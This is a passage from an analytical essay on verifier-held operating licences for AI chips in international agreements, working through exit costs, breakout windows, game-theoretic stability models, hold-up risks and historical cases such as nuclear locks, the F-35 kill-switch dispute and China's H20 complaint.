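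Smaller breaches are harder to punish. An owner might refuse one inspection, or run an unexplained job for two days on a few thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart think it will probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power consumption when the owner is trying to deceive. If the verifier is unsure of the evidence and its only penalty is to stop every chip, it may well keep signing licences, and the owner can then test how much the verifier will tolerate.

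Schelling advises dividing the penalty in such cases. Stopping foreign aid altogether would hurt both sides so much that the recipient may not believe it will happen, but a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable, and a few cuts will show that more would follow. A verifier could likewise refuse 2 per cent of the licences after a missed inspection and restore them once the inspection had taken place.

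He also advised tying penalties to visible acts and leaving little room for discretion. For chips, this would mean penalising a late inspection or a broken seal, which both sides can observe, instead of an intention to cheat. But an owner may then sometimes lose licences over an accident.

### Renewing licences while the owner complies

An owner that expects to lose its chips whatever it does has no reason to comply, so the verifier needs to pair its threat with a promise that a compliant owner will keep its chips. Schelling shows this with a small game. The first player gets 5 points if he ignores the second player's demand and suffers no penalty. The second threatens a penalty that would cut this to 1. But if the first player gives in, the second does best by taking advantage of him, which leaves the first with 0. The first player therefore defies the threat, because 1 point is better than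 none. The threat works only if the second player also makes a binding promise that assures the first of 4 points for giving in.

With licences too, the threat of losing its chips after a breach gives the owner a reason to comply only if good behaviour really does bring renewal. But the hardware that lets the verifier withhold a licence for a breach also lets it withhold one for any other reason, and the more the owner depends on the licences, the more the verifier may be tempted to demand in return.

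The usual reply is that a verifier who stops renewing without cause would lose the agreement. The owner would end its own restraint, and other states would be unlikely to accept licences from that verifier again. Schelling similarly argues that trust can last between parties who expect many future dealings, because by cheating once they would lose all the later ones. The threat of these losses deters the verifier most when it values the future of the agreement highly. It protects the owner least when the verifier thinks it is about to win a decisive lead, which is when the owner would most need protection.

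### An illustrative calculation

How much an owner loses by leaving depends on four quantities: how many of its chips are licensed, what each is worth per day, how long it takes to replace them, and how much time is left on the current licences. The exit cost is then

licensed chips × value per day × (replacement time − time left on licences),

and the computing power available in the breakout window is

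licensed chips × time left on licences.

A hypothetical owner has 1,000,000 chips, of which 60 per cent are licensed. Each chip provides computing worth $2 an hour, or $48 a day. Replacing the licensed chips would take 540 days, and the verifier has just renewed every licence for 30 days. If the owner leaves now, its 600,000 licensed chips run for another 30 days, providing 18 million chip-days of computing. They then stand idle for 510 days, and the owner loses 306 million chip-days, worth about $14.7 billion.

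With licences of seven days, the chips stand idle for 533 days and the loss rises to about $15.35 billion, an increase of 4.5 per cent. The breakout window shrinks far more, from 18 million chip-days to 4.2 million. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Idle chip-days | Exit cost | Chip-days in breakout window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 30-day licences | 306 million | $14.7 billion | 18 million |
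| 7-day licences | 320 million | $15.35 billion | 4.2 million |
| Only 30 per cent of chips licensed | 153 million | $7.3 billion | 9 million |
| Replacement takes 180 days | 90 million | $4.3 billion | 18 million |
| Owner unlocks all chips after 60 days | 18 million | $0.9 billion | 18 million |

A shorter licence mainly reduces the head start that an owner gets by leaving. It has little effect on the exit cost, because a few weeks is short compared with a replacement time of a year and a half. The exit cost depends much more on the lock, the owner's access to new chips and the share of chips in the scheme. Licence length has a large effect on the exit cost only if the owner can recover quickly. For example, if the owner could unlock its chips after 60 days, shortening licences from 30 days to 7 would raise the exit cost from $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion.

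Licences lasting days can limit what an owner does after leaving, but they can still leave enough time for a large training run before they expire. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. A run of 10^25 operations, the larger size in Shavit's inspection estimates, would then take about 290,000 chip-days, or half a day if the owner could use all 600,000 chips together. A seven-day licence would leave time for a run 14 times as large, and a 30-day licence for one 62 times as large.

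The verifier can also reduce the head start by staggering renewals. If the 30-day licences expire evenly over the month, they have 15 days left on average, and the window falls to 9 million chip-days without more renewals. Weekly licences would raise the number of renewals from about 7 million a year to 31 million, and each renewal has a small chance of going wrong. For flexHEG firmware updates, Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month at first, so that engineers can correct errors quickly, and longer lifetimes as the firmware becomes stable. They would shorten the lifetimes again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

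The $14.7 billion figure is rough. It assumes that all the replacement chips arrive together on day 540. If they arrived steadily from the day of exit, the loss would be about $6.9 billion. The figure also values the chips at their rental price, and a government in a race for military advantage may value them quite differently. Such a government would ask whether it could still win after losing 60 per cent of its chips, rather than compare the loss with a data centre's profits.

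### A model of when agreements hold

Aarne and Petrie examine that decision with a model of two rival powers. Each can keep an agreement on AI or secretly break it. Once one side detects a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each side of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, so 1.5 means that a side values victory one and a half times as much as cooperation.
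- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that defects first wins the race, assuming no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The side that defects first can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Its rival can expect the same expression with 1 − P(W|D) as the last term. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

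U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Each prefers to help if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player prefers to defect even if the other cooperates.

In one example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 per cent, so the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. They support the 10 per cent with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their figure is higher because the survey estimate allowed for states possibly cooperating, and they expect more risk without cooperation. They also count disasters short of extinction.

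The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. These thresholds all follow from the inequality:

| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Between equal rivals, even a defector who is caught immediately has about a 50 per cent chance of winning. If U(W) is 3 and the risk is 10 per cent, even immediate detection would not preserve the agreement. Aarne and Petrie chose a U(W) of 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. The optimistic result assumes that governments are closer to the second, more cautious kind.

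One of their general rules does not follow from the inequality. They state that cooperation is stable once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), whatever the defector's chance of winning. If the defector is certain to win, the correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), which equals theirs only when U(W) is 2. With U(W) at 3 and P(doom) at 40 per cent, cooperation should be stable under their rule, yet a defector with a 60 per cent chance of winning has an expected payoff of 1.08, more than cooperation offers. The error does not affect their worked examples, which use the inequality itself.

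The model also applies to the decision to join. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race could expect a payoff of 1.08 under the example's assumptions, so it would stay out. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that such a leader might join under plausible assumptions, but in their own example the agreement is worth slightly less to it than racing.

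The paper acknowledges several simplifications in its model. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, but the model values both outcomes at 0, which makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to 68 per cent. The model also treats defection as all or nothing, although states could refuse one inspection or do some private research into breaking the locks. An agreement might recover from a small breach if the offender had gained little and accepted more intrusive inspections for a time.

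### Verification alone and enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, the chips produce proof of the work they have done, but nothing in the hardware stops a state from breaking the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than enforced rules, provided it addresses the risks that led to the agreement. When one state defects from a verification-only agreement, the other can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted, so the first defector gains little and P(W|D) stays near 50 per cent. With enforced rules, a state that secretly learns how to bypass the locks can use all its chips while its rival remains bound. The rival may take a long time to unlock its own, so P(W|D)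 rises. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of such a one-sided failure could be enough to keep important states from joining.

Verification alone leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, they could very quickly start racing with methods it had banned. In the model this raises P(doom), which makes defection less attractive but its consequences worse. Enforced rules would be better if a brief violation could bring decisive victory or cause a catastrophe. With near-real-time checking, a defector would need to succeed within perhaps hours, which in 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not consider particularly plausible.

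They treat operating licences as a separate tool that could supplement either kind. Added to verification alone, a switch held by the verifier would lower the owner's chance of winning after a breach. If that chance would otherwise be 80 per cent, defection would be worth 1.08 in their example. If losing its licensed chips cut the chance to 50 per cent, defection would be worth only 0.68, and the owner would do better to stay.

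The same switch would improve the verifier's chances if it defected, because the verifier could stop the owner's chips and begin the race with its own still running. If this gave it a 90 per cent chance of winning, defection would be worth 1.22 to the verifier under the same assumptions. A commitment by the owner alone may therefore not stabilise an agreement, since it makes the verifier's promise harder to believe even as it makes the owner's more credible. The probabilities are invented to illustrate this problem.

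### The case for cheap exit

A high exit cost helps an agreement only if states join, and governments are reluctant to join agreements they cannot leave. Arms-control treaties commonly allow withdrawal, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. In the example, where exit costs $14.7 billion, a government that saw a one-in-five chance of someday wanting to leave would count about $2.9 billion as an expected cost of joining. It might also be unsure what later governments would need.

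An owner may have a good reason to leave, such as cheating by the other side, obsolete rules or a change in who controls the verifier. The switch imposes the same loss on an owner that leaves for these reasons as on one that leaves to race ahead. Easy exit protects the honest owner, and in Aarne and Petrie's model the freedom to respond immediately also reduces what the other side gains by defecting. If each party can resume unrestricted work within a day, neither can expect to gain much by being first.

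Low exit costs make an agreement more fragile, though. A change of government or a false report of cheating could end it overnight, and each side would have to plan for that. Accepting an exit cost can also signal that a party intends to stay. Williamson notes that hostages can help to screen partners as well as to keep them honest, since a party that intends to leave will be less willing to pledge something valuable. Others cannot easily tell whether an owner that insists on low exit costs is being prudent or planning to leave.

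An agreement could treat open withdrawal more gently than a breach. It might require the verifier to keep renewing licences for 90 days after an owner gives notice. In the example, this would reduce the exit cost only from $14.7 billion to $13 billion, while the breakout window would grow to 54 million chip-days. A notice period would therefore greatly weaken the verifier's protection against breakout and do little for the owner except give it time to negotiate. Withdrawal would become much cheaper only if the verifier unlocked the chips at the end of the notice period, but then an owner planning to race could give notice and wait.

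The parties could instead begin with a low exit cost and raise it. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but each fears the other will not pay. If they divide the sum into many small gifts and take turns, neither ever risks more than one gift. Similarly, an owner could license 5 per cent of its chips at first and add more as the verifier renewed on time and kept its side of the agreement. With 50,000 licensed chips, leaving would cost about $1.2 billion. That would deter very little, so the agreement would have to rely at first on quick detection and on each side's freedom to respond.

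## The verifier's leverage over the owner

When the verifier holds the licence switch, the hardware enforces the owner's promise to comply but not the verifier's promise to renew licences. An owner that stops complying loses the use of its chips, but the verifier can stop renewing licences and still run all of its own. A treaty can oblige the verifier to sign renewals, but the owner's chips will not run without the signature, even if the owner is legally entitled to it.

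This imbalance comes from the dead man's switch. A chip stops whenever no licence arrives, so whoever can withhold the licence can stop it for any reason. Petrie and colleagues contrast licences with general rules, which would normally be the same for everyone, so it would be hard for whoever writes the rules to single out one actor. A verifier can base a licence decision on things the chip cannot detect, such as a refused inspection at another site, which makes licences more useful against cheating but also easier to abuse.

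CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that licences that run down with use are consistent and predictable for the user. The owner can predict when a licence will run out, but the verifier decides whether the owner gets another.

### Hold-up

Economists call this danger hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with a printing press that costs its owner $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 a day to run. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, moving it would bring in only $1,000 a day, and the only other publisher who wants it would pay $3,500. The first publisher can then cut its payment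 to just over $3,500, and the owner does better to accept, despite losing almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the owner's loss could reach $3,000 a day before moving the press became the better choice.

A chip owner under a verifier's licence resembles the press owner with no second publisher, because only the verifier can sign the licence. Before joining, the owner could have bought unlocked chips or stayed out. Afterwards, a chip that earns $48 a day with a licence earns almost nothing without one. Williamson called this "ex post small numbers opportunism", a phrase that Klein and colleagues cite.

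Hold-up can also come from the supplier's side. A press owner can believably threaten to take the press away, even illegally, because a newspaper loses a great deal in the few days before a court can act. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. Chip owners also differ in how long they can wait. A two-week outage only delays a research project, but a hospital or an air-defence system may not be able to wait two hours. The verifier's leverage therefore depends on how urgently the owner needs its chips as well as on how many of them are licensed.

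Fear of hold-up is costly even if nobody ever makes a demand. Klein and colleagues expect a party that fears hold-up to pay for standby facilities and avoid investments that would lock it in. A chip owner might keep a reserve of unlicensed chips or build its own factories. Either would lower its exit cost and so make its promise to comply less believable.

### A chokepoint by design

States can exploit dependence on a larger scale. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that the networks connecting economies tend to develop hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can coerce others by collecting the information that passes through it (the panopticon effect) or by cutting them off (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2021) defines the term more broadly as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining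 advantage.

Each request to renew a chip's licence identifies the chip, so the verifier could count the chips in operation. If licences run down with use, requests also arrive faster when the chips are used more heavily, and the verifier might notice a surge in computing before a military operation. It could then refuse the next renewals.

Farrell and Newman add that a state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies suited to using it. The United States and its allies could cut banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange transfers. On the internet, the American government gathered huge amounts of information but lacked the institutions to make its companies shut others out. This suggests that a law in the verifier's own state could serve as a safeguard, by obliging the signing agency to renew licences and denying the government any power to instruct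 it. The protection would be limited, because governments change their institutions when they feel threatened, as the United States did when it passed laws widening surveillance after the attacks of September 2001.

SWIFT and the internet became hubs mostly because centralised networks were efficient, and governments found political uses for them later. A licensing authority would be a chokepoint from its first day. States would know this before joining and could demand safeguards, ask for compensation or stay out. They would also have to consider that the verifier's aims may change. In May 2018, for example, the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms, despite protests from its European allies.

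Leverage tends to weaken with use. After the United States initially cut the Chinese company ZTE off from global supply chains, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only as long as they gain more than they lose from it. An owner that faces repeated demands has a reason to invest in unlocked chips, which reduces the verifier's leverage and weakens the owner's commitment. But this takes years, and a verifier that expects to gain a decisive lead sooner may not care.

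### What a threat is worth

A simple bargaining model gives a rough price for the leverage. Let D_o be what a shut-off would cost the owner and D_v what it would cost the verifier. The verifier demands a concession worth c in return for renewing the licences. An owner that gives in avoids the loss D_o but pays c, so it gains D_o − c compared with a shut-off. The verifier avoids the loss D_v and receives c, so it gains D_v + c. If the two split the total gain equally, then D_o − c = D_v + c, and therefore

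c = (D_o − D_v)/2.

Suppose a shut-off would cost the owner $14.7 billion, the exit cost in the earlier hypothetical case, and the verifier $4.7 billion, through lost business and the end of the owner's restraint. The owner then concedes $5 billion for renewals it had already been promised, and each side is $9.7 billion better off than after a shut-off. The concession could also be a trade deal, a vote or access to technology.

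An equal split is only one possibility. If the verifier can take a share s of the total gain, the concession is s(D_o + D_v) − D_v. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Owner's loss | Verifier's loss | Verifier's share | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $14.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| Verifier is the stronger bargainer | $14.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 75% | $9.9 billion |
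| Both would lose equally | $14.7 billion | $14.7 billion | 50% | None |
| Verifier would gain $3 billion from a shut-off | $14.7 billion | −$3 billion | 50% | $8.9 billion |
| Owner can replace its chips in 180 days | $4.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 50% | −$0.2 billion |

The minus sign in the last row means that the verifier has slightly more to lose than the owner. If either side could extract a concession in that case, it would be the owner, by threatening to leave.

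The model also assumes the verifier makes a single demand, although it can make another at the next renewal. An owner that pays gets only one more licence lifetime, unless it secures something lasting in return. The owner can use that time to order other chips, which should make later demands smaller.

### When the owner would not believe the threat

Whether the verifier can get the $5 billion depends mainly on whether the owner believes it would carry out the shut-off. If the owner refuses to pay, the verifier must either carry out the shut-off and lose $4.7 billion or carry on as before. In a single encounter it would do better to carry on, and an owner that knows this can refuse. An unsure owner would compare the demand with its expected loss. Paying $5 billion to avoid a loss of $14.7 billion makes sense only if the chance of a shut-off is above 34 per cent.

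A verifier that gains from stopping a rival's chips has a reason to carry out a threat to refuse licences. One that licenses several owners might accept a loss from refusing one of them to show the others that it will act on its threats. A verifier could also threaten to refuse only a small share of the licences. Refusing 2 per cent would stop 12,000 of the owner's 600,000 licensed chips and cost the owner $576,000 a day, while the verifier might lose very little.

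The verifier can threaten the owner without admitting it. Klein and colleagues mention that a printing press owner who wants a higher rent can claim breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs, which the publisher would find hard to disprove. A verifier could likewise delay licence renewals and blame its signing system.

The verifier's threat to shut off the chips is least believable while the owner complies, because the verifier would then lose the owner's restraint and perhaps the trust of other states by carrying it out. After a serious breach, the owner's restraint is already gone, so the verifier has less to lose.

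### Demands unrelated to the agreement

A verifier that wants lower tariffs could delay renewals until it gets them. Published conditions for refusal help most against this. If the agreement lists the permitted grounds, such as a missed inspection, a broken seal or a failed attestation, everyone can see that tariffs are not among them. The verifier would then lose more trust by refusing, which raises D_v. The list should also cover delay, for example by treating a valid request as refused if the verifier does not answer within two days. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states explicitly limit any such agreement to genuine threats to international security and write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions.

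But a published list also shows the owner what it can do without losing licences. AI methods change quickly, and until the parties agreed to amend the list, an owner could use a new technique that it didn't cover. A general clause about other serious threats would close such gaps, but it would also give the verifier back much of its discretion.

A notice period would give the owner time to find other chips or allies. But if the verifier only promises 90 days' notice, it can break that promise as easily as its promise to renew. The owner is safer if it already holds the licences. The verifier could issue licences for 120 days and replace them every 30 days, so the owner always had at least 90 days left. An owner that withdrew just after a renewal would have 72 million chip-days of computing, four times as much as with 30-day licences.

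Aarne and Petrie note that some people could welcome the power to hold such a system hostage, because a group of states might use it to press for safer AI or a fairer distribution of benefits. That argument is weaker for a single verifier, which would decide alone what counted as fair.

### False accusations of breach

A verifier could invent a breach as a pretext or report one by mistake. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. These results came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners that disguise their work. Ansari also found no published study of how often monitoring based on power readings alone raises false alarms.

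Even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate would produce many false accusations. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 large jobs as scientific work and 10 of them are really forbidden training runs. If the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 9 or 10 of the forbidden runs and about 50 honestly declared jobs, so roughly five out of six accusations would be wrong.

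Arbitration lets a third party examine the evidence, and it protects the owner if licence renewals continue until the decision. Klein and colleagues list compulsory arbitration as one way to save the cost of going to court. Their example of that cost is Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium and was still in litigation nearly three years later. A case that long would outlast the 540 days it takes the hypothetical owner to replace its chips, so arbitration would have to finish within weeks.

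Arbitration would also give more time to an owner that had cheated. If a month of arbitration followed a fresh 30-day licence, the owner would have 36 million chip-days before its chips stopped, instead of 18 million. The verifier could limit this by stopping only the chips in dispute. If the suspicious work ran on 5,000 chips, stopping them for 30 days would cost the owner $7.2 million, which the verifier could repay if the arbitrators rejected the accusation.

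### A shut-off in a crisis or war

In a war, the verifier may stop renewals to weaken the owner, or because no official will sign licences for an enemy. Lost trust and arbitration matter little by then. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case for firmware updates, in which a state finds a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. A verifier could do the same with licences.

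The owner needs protection that works without the verifier's cooperation. Longer licences provide some, since a chip with six months left on its licence can run through a short crisis. But in Petrie's 2025 design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. After a power cut, which is likely in a war, a data centre would need new licences immediately.

Exempting some chips avoids this problem. The best candidates are chips whose work cannot wait, such as those in hospitals, payment systems or air defence. The exempt chips would have to stay physically separate from the licensed ones, because sharing a building would make it easier for an owner to use them for work that should run on licensed chips. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI chips in the same building as important non-AI computing, but their reason is that cutting the power in an emergency would stop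 both. Licences avoid that harm because they can stop individual chips.

The table shows what the main safeguards would cost the commitment in the hypothetical case. The owner leaves just after a renewal and needs 540 days to replace its chips:

| Arrangement | Exit cost | Chip-days available after exit |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day licences | $14.7 billion | 18 million |
| 30-day licences and a month of arbitration | $13.8 billion | 36 million |
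| 180-day licences | $10.4 billion | 108 million |
| 30-day licences, with 120,000 of the 600,000 chips exempt | $11.8 billion | 14.4 million on licensed chips, 64.8 million on exempt ones |

The owner could also misuse the exemption without leaving the agreement. At the rate assumed earlier, 120,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about two and a half days. A verifier would find exempt military chips especially hard to accept, since it would struggle to inspect them and may fear military AI most.

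To limit what exempt chips can do, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a baseline that allows small computations, or the use of models already approved as safe, but no frontier research. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights. If licences worked this way, refusing one would stop frontier research but keep essential services running. They warn that the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

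### Errors and stolen keys

The verifier's signing key creates risks for both sides. If the verifier lost it, the owner's chips would stop permanently. A thief could use it to license the chips without the verifier's consent, and if the thief worked for the owner, this would end the commitment without any tampering with the chips.

The backup copies that Petrie recommends protect the owner against the loss of the key, but each one also gives a thief another target. A stolen key would be hard to replace, because his main design fixes the matching public key in the chip's circuits during manufacture. The verifier could issue a new key for future chips, but existing chips would still accept the stolen key. He suggests using separate keys for different batches, which would limit the damage. With 60 batches of 10,000 chips, the theft of one key would free less than 2 per cent of the owner's licensed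 chips.

Ordinary failures of the signing system are more likely than theft, and longer licences reduce the number of chips they stop. Suppose the system fails for three days and each chip requests a new licence only when the old one runs out. If 30-day licences expire evenly over the month, 60,000 of the 600,000 chips stop before the system recovers. With seven-day licences, about 257,000 stop. The owner may not be able to tell such a failure from deliberate pressure, so the verifier would need to let outsiders examine its signing records. This would not reduce the commitment's exit cost or breakout time, although outsiders might learn from the records how much each owner had used its chips.

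### Can leverage and commitment be separated?

There is a good argument that the verifier's leverage cannot be separated from the credibility of the owner's promise. A shut-off would cost the owner $14.7 billion, which makes its promise believable but also lets the verifier demand concessions. Longer licences and exemptions weaken both effects by reducing that loss. And since the chip has to stop when the verifier sends nothing, nobody can build in a rule that it stops only after a genuine breach.

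The bargaining formula also includes what the verifier would lose, and an agreement can raise that loss for unjustified refusals alone. Besides arbitration, Klein and colleagues mention bonding, in which a party deposits something that it forfeits if it breaks its word. Suppose the verifier deposits $10 billion with a third state and forfeits it if it refuses licences without a proven breach. An unjustified shut-off would then cost the verifier $14.7 billion, as much as it would cost the owner, and the concession in the formula would fall to zero. The owner would still lose $14.7 billion by cheating. The deposit would therefore remove the verifier's leverage without weakening the owner's commitment, provided that the third state would keep the forfeited money and that $10 billion matters to a government on the brink of war.

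A verifier that must prove a breach will sometimes fail to, so it will punish fewer real breaches. Whether it still deters depends on how much more likely the owner is to lose its licences after cheating than while complying. That difference, multiplied by the owner's loss, is the expected cost of a breach. The percentages below are invented, and the cases that require proof include a month of arbitration:

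| Verifier | Chance of refusal after a breach | Chance of refusal while complying | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion, rarely misused | 80% | 2% | $11.5 billion |
| Full discretion, often misused | 80% | 40% | $5.9 billion |
| Must prove a breach, good evidence | 50% | 2% | $6.6 billion |
| Must prove a breach, poor evidence | 30% | 2% | $3.9 billion |

If cheating were worth $5 billion to the owner, only the verifier with poor evidence would fail to deter it. Full discretion works best when the verifier rarely misuses it, but the owner cannot know in advance that it will get such a verifier. If the verifier often misuses its discretion, requiring proof improves deterrence when the evidence is good, because an owner that expects to lose its licences anyway has less reason to comply. If the evidence is poor, requiring proof deters less than full discretion does,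 even discretion that is often misused. A verifier that must prove breaches can therefore still deter cheating, as long as it can prove a fair share of real breaches.

### Who judges the proof

The limit does little to constrain a verifier that decides for itself whether it has proved a breach. The technical proposals mostly leave it to others to settle who should decide. Petrie treats the authorisation decision as outside the scope of his design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a pause button for AI development and makes verification depend on a trusted authority that controls renewals.

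The parties could make the judge's task easier by requiring the owner to supply signed proof of compliance with each renewal request. The main ground for refusal would then be missing or invalid proof, and anyone with the right public key could repeat the check. But such proof covers only what the chips record. If the verifier accuses the owner of training a model on secret chips outside the scheme, the evidence may come from satellites or spies, and the verifier may not want to show it to a panel. The owner will not want to lose $14.7 billion over evidence it has never seen.

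A panel also needs a way to enforce its decision when it rules for the owner. It could have its own signing key, so that chips accepted a licence from either the verifier or the panel. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar arrangement for firmware, in which a single approver's signature could extend the life of the current version when the others cannot agree on a new one. If the panel had its own key, the verifier could no longer stop the chips alone. But the owner could keep its chips running after a real breach by corrupting or pressuring only the panel, so the verifier would need as much confidence in the panel as the owner did.

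## How states and firms have received one-sided switches

No state has yet run its AI chips on licences from a rival. The closest evidence on whether a state would accept such licences comes from cases in which a buyer feared that a supplier could stop its equipment from working. The older cases concern nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft, and the recent ones concern AI chips. In the chip disputes, people often confuse tracking, which shows where a chip is, with disabling, which stops it from working. An owner may tolerate tracking but refuse disabling.

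### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, first on weapons kept in allied countries, where US officials worried that a rogue officer or a host government might seize one. They also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech.

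The Soviet Union could use the idea without American hardware, because its engineers could build their own locks and its leaders would hold the codes. The locks guarded each state against its own officers and gave its rival no power over the weapons. A licence switch that stays with the chip's owner is much the same.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why some rivals receive this kind of help and others do not. Ding argues that this depends partly on the technology. One state can pass a simple idea to another in a speech, but sharing a complex safety system requires long cooperation between weapons scientists, who have to trust each other enough to share unwritten know-how. A chip licence that both sides could rely on would be a complex system, so on Ding's argument the engineers would need a working relationship before the hardware could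 be of much use.

David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on helping Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal. The money paid for equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but not for permissive action links. Some American officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Clinton administration had earlier decided not to share them with China because it had the same concern about China. Pakistani officials suspected that American parts in their warheads might hide a switch that would let Washington turn the weapons off. Pakistan has since said that it developed its own code locks.

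Each side's fear made the other's harder to resolve, because Pakistan could have checked for a hidden switch only by studying the design closely, which was what worried the Americans. Makers of AI chips face the same conflict between allowing inspection and protecting trade secrets.

### The F-35 dispute

In early March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. President Trump was also pressing Denmark to give up Greenland. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could ground the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many of their air forces fly or have ordered. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the F-35 was more than a rumour, although he thought it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through its mission-planning system.

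Officials denied that such a switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its aircraft from outside, and the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch.

No public evidence has contradicted these denials, but much of the worry remains. F-35 owners depend on the United States for spare parts, software and mission data (the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles). If the deliveries stopped, the aircraft would still fly at first, but it would become harder to maintain and less likely to survive over a defended country.

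Withholding a chip licence would work like stopping these deliveries, but much faster, so a government that worries about the F-35 would have more reason to worry about the licence. An air force that lost American support might have weeks or months to look for parts elsewhere, whereas a chip on a 30-day licence would stop completely within the month.

The dispute led some buyers to reconsider the F-35. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, questioned whether Portugal should buy the aircraft when its allies had become less predictable, and Canada reviewed its order. In Denmark, the chairman of parliament's defence committee, Rasmus Jarlov, said he regretted his part in choosing it. But in October 2025 the Danish government announced it would buy 16 more. Denmark already had the pilots, hangars and training for the F-35, and no European manufacturer sold a comparable stealth fighter. Its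 decision suggests that a state can increase a dependence it dislikes when the alternatives are worse.

### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to stay within American export limits on China. The American government still restricted its sale in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking on exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

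The complaint treated tracking chips and disabling them as one danger. The main bill then before the US Congress would have required tracking and ordered a study of ways to disable smuggled chips, which could have led to a further requirement. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

Nobody outside Nvidia can easily confirm that, but the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. The regulator also had an economic reason to discourage purchases, because China wants its companies to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei. It may have complained out of a real security fear, a wish to protect those makers, or both.

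The questioning continued when Nvidia developed its own location check. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that estimates a chip's location, and that the regulator had asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia again denied it. The tool therefore met the same suspicion as a kill switch, although it was optional and had no announced ability to stop anything.

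### Nvidia's public case against kill switches

Nvidia set out its position on 5 August 2025 in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would eventually find and use. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993. The government would have held a spare key to it, but researchers found weaknesses in the design and the project failed. Reber also compared buying a chip with a kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

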